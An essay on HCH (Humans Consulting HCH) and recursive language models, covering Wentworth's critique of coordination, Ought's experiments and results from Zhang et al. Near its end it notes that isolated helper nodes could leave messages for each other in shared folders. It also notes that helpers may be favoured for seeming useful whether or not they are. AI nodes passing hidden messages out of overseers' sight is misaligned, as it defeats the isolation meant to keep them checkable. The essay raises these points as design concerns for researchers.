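John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that results like these should surprise nobody who has worked in an organisation. He calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy. In his view, the hard part of any large project is coordination, which means dividing the work so that people who each know a little still produce something that fits together. He grants that some work divides well, such as work on assembly lines and in competitive markets. But he argues that a plan to solve alignment by dividing it up has to divide every subproblem, and that a single subproblem people can't divide without losing something crucial is enough to ruin the result.

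An engineer who agreed with him described designing devices in teams of about ten. The members had to explain things to each other constantly until they all understood much of the whole design, because the best way to solve a problem with a laser might be to change an algorithm, or to notice that the customer's requirements weren't quite what everyone had thought. He was sure the project would have collapsed if the ten people had been replaced with 100, each working a tenth of the time.

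The main reply was that a tree of copies differs from a company in two ways. First, the copies all want the same thing. Economic theories of why firms are inefficient nearly always assume that people have different interests, and without that assumption most of the inefficiency in the theories disappears. Second, copies are easy to add, so a tree can assign as many nodes to coordination as it needs, while a company has to economise on managers.

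Wentworth didn't think selfishness was the main problem. He said most bureaucrats are decent people who try to help. He had worked at startups of about 20 people where hardly anyone competed for credit, and coordination was still difficult. Someone else in the discussion supported him with the example of a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely, but they spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They solved this by charging each other a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. They already had the same aim, and the price gave them information about how much each person's plans would cost the others.

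On the second point, Wentworth argued that if extra coordinators were so useful, organisations would already spend much of their budget on them. He admitted that organisations might hold back for another reason, since managers do the hiring and may not want rivals.

Wentworth was more impressed by a further reply, that every node in the tree is the same model. The designers of a tree can therefore develop an elaborate procedure once and use it everywhere, whereas a company has to teach its procedures to each employee separately. He accepted this, but said that if the scheme depended on this advantage, it should play a much larger part in the proposals, and researchers should make testing it on people a priority.

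Ought's experiments don't settle the argument. The players in Relay wanted to solve the puzzles together and mostly failed, which supports Wentworth's claim that common goals aren't enough. But they were strangers with different skills and no shared procedure, so they lacked what his critics relied on. Before the experiment, one critic had predicted that a hard puzzle would take more than 50 times as long in relay, but he still expected copies of himself to do well if they had time to develop a way of working together.

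The argument also bears on the choice between weak and strong HCH. Wentworth thought that copies of himself would probably refuse to work in an infinite bureaucracy but would do fine in something more like a society, with small teams, public forums and rewards for solving problems. Another participant pointed out that strong HCH can support such a society, since pointers let nodes find and consult each other across the tree. He added that this works only if each person reliably passes on the pointers others need, which he didn't think we could count on.

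Wentworth saw a disadvantage in letting nodes call on the same helper repeatedly. He expected helpers to face the pressures that shape firms in a market. People will presumably return to helpers whose answers they like, which favours helpers who seem useful whether or not they are. In weak HCH, no helper can attract repeat users, although persuasive ideas can still spread through answers.

### Language models with the text in a variable

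Ought's early attempts to replace people with language models were modest. In 2019 it trained GPT-2 to split questions such as "Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?" into parts, look up each part on Google and combine the results. Ought reported that the system answered correctly about 30% of a standard set of such questions. Models have since become good enough to run entire trees without people.

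Two separate systems are called recursive language models, one close to weak HCH and the other to strong HCH. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the design from Yang and colleagues' proofs, in which each call returns only an answer. It studies how such models learn, compared with models that write out all their reasoning in one sequence.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, added pointers. Their system stores the user's text as a variable in a Python session. The root model receives only the text's length, a short passage from the beginning, and instructions for accessing the rest. The root then writes code to print a few lines, cut the text into sections, or send thousands of sections to helper models in a loop. If the code prints too much, the system shows the root a shortened version. The helpers' answers go into new variables,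 which the root can join into a final answer longer than anything it could read itself. In the court record example, nodes assembled the list of 10,000 statements in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on four kinds of question:

- questions about how a large body of code works
- questions whose answers are spread over a few of 1,000 documents
- questions that depend on the meaning of nearly every line of a text
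- questions that depend on nearly every pair of entries in a text

They also tested versions without the variable and without helpers, which shows roughly what each part contributes. The table gives scores out of 100 with GPT-5 as the root model.

| Where the text was, and who helped | Code | 1,000 documents | Every line | Every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's context, no helpers | 24 | 0 | 44 | 0.1 |
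| In the model's context, with helpers | 24 | 0 | 40 | 28.4 |
| In a variable, no helpers | 58 | 88 | 36 | 43.9 |
| In a variable, one level of helpers | 62 | 91.3 | 56 | 58 |
| In a variable, up to three levels of helpers | 58 | 92 | 58 | 76 |

For code and documents, nearly all the improvement comes from the variable. These texts were often too long for GPT-5 to read at once, so helpers were of little use until the root could refer to text it hadn't read. The same problem stops a weak tree from starting on the court record.

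Helpers also make a real difference when every line or every pair matters. Sorting lines by meaning requires reading them, but Zhang and colleagues found that models without helpers tended to search for keywords instead. The questions about pairs most resemble the search for contradictions between witnesses. The texts were only about 32,000 tokens long (a token is a short word or part of one), well within what GPT-5 can read, but it scored almost nothing when it answered directly. So dividing the work can help even when one model can read the whole text.

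Comparing the second and fourth rows comes closest to testing weak trees against trees with pointers, but the agents in those rows differ in more than where they keep the text. The helpers in the last two rows were also a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, so the nodes weren't copies of the root. The samples were small, with only 20 questions about every pair and 50 about every line, so the difference between 56 and 58 on the questions about every line is a single question.

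### When more levels make things worse

GPT-5 generally did as well or better as the tree got deeper, while Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, often did worse. Going from one level of helpers to three lowered Qwen3-Coder's score on code from 56 to 44 and on questions about every line from 48 to 32, though its score on the 1,000 documents rose from 44.7 to 68.7. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to syntax errors. Qwen3-Coder often wrote code that didn't run, and in a deeper tree the helpers also have to write code, so they fail in the same way. This agrees with the theory that nodes must be more reliable as the tree grows. It also shows that the machinery for handling pointers can cause mistakes.

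The way a model splits the question matters as much as how many levels it uses. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of long reasoning problems whose parts depend on each other. It solved 38.7% directly and 50.6% as the root of a tree, but the effect varied widely by subject. Its score rose from 36.6% to 93% on chess problems and fell from 26% to 5.6% on mathematics. With added hints about how to break the problems down, it scored 32% on mathematics and 65.6% overall.

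According to Hubinger's theorems, a good strategy exists for each problem in a class, but someone still has to find it. In these experiments, the researchers did part of that work. A model with pointers and helpers can do much worse than the same model alone if it divides the problem badly, and the rules of both versions of HCH allow this.

Models can learn to divide problems better. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of the larger Qwen model acting as the root of a tree. Its scores on the four kinds of question rose by a median of 28.3%, even though the examples came from other tasks. This resembles amplification and distillation, except that the small model learned to run the tree, whereas distillation would teach it to give the tree's answer directly. The result is encouraging evidence that models can pick up decomposition quickly, but it provides little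 evidence about whether one model can absorb the work of many.

### What the scores leave out

Experiments on language models mostly measure whether the final answer is right and how much it cost. Zhang and colleagues found that their system cost about as much as the alternatives on average, though a few runs became very expensive when the model struggled. They did not measure whether a person could find the faulty step in the record of a run, or whether pointers made this easier. They describe the best ways of putting guardrails on such systems as "highly underexplored". *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* measured how well people check an argument in pieces, but only under weak rules. The claim that strong trees are harder to check therefore still rests on theory.

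High scores also don't show whether a tree of language models can be trusted in the way HCH is supposed to be. That trust depends on the person in the tree, and GPT-5 isn't a copy of a careful person. If it answers every question about pairs correctly, we learn that the division of labour works but nothing about the nodes' motives.

Language models have one advantage over people as subjects, because researchers can save a model's context exactly. They could finally test real follow-up messages by putting the same question to the saved helper and to a fresh helper with a pointer to the saved one's notes, then counting how often each is right. This would take very little effort compared with Ought's months of human work.

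### Keeping nodes apart

Comparing weak and strong trees also requires the weak nodes to be isolated, which is difficult to arrange with people. In the film review experiment, Ought had too few participants to give everyone a single step, so many judged several steps of the same argument. Ought tried to avoid this when assigning work, and it discarded judgments from people who said, when asked, that they had picked up extra context. But it still listed this contamination among the experiment's flaws. The people answering SAT questions met in a chat to discuss strategy, so they too shared more than the text in their workspaces.

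Software doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If two helpers can write to the same folder, for example, one can leave a message there for the other. A rule that nodes may exchange only questions and answers therefore isn't enough to keep them apart. Designers who want the protections of weak HCH also have to close such shared channels and check that they stay closed.
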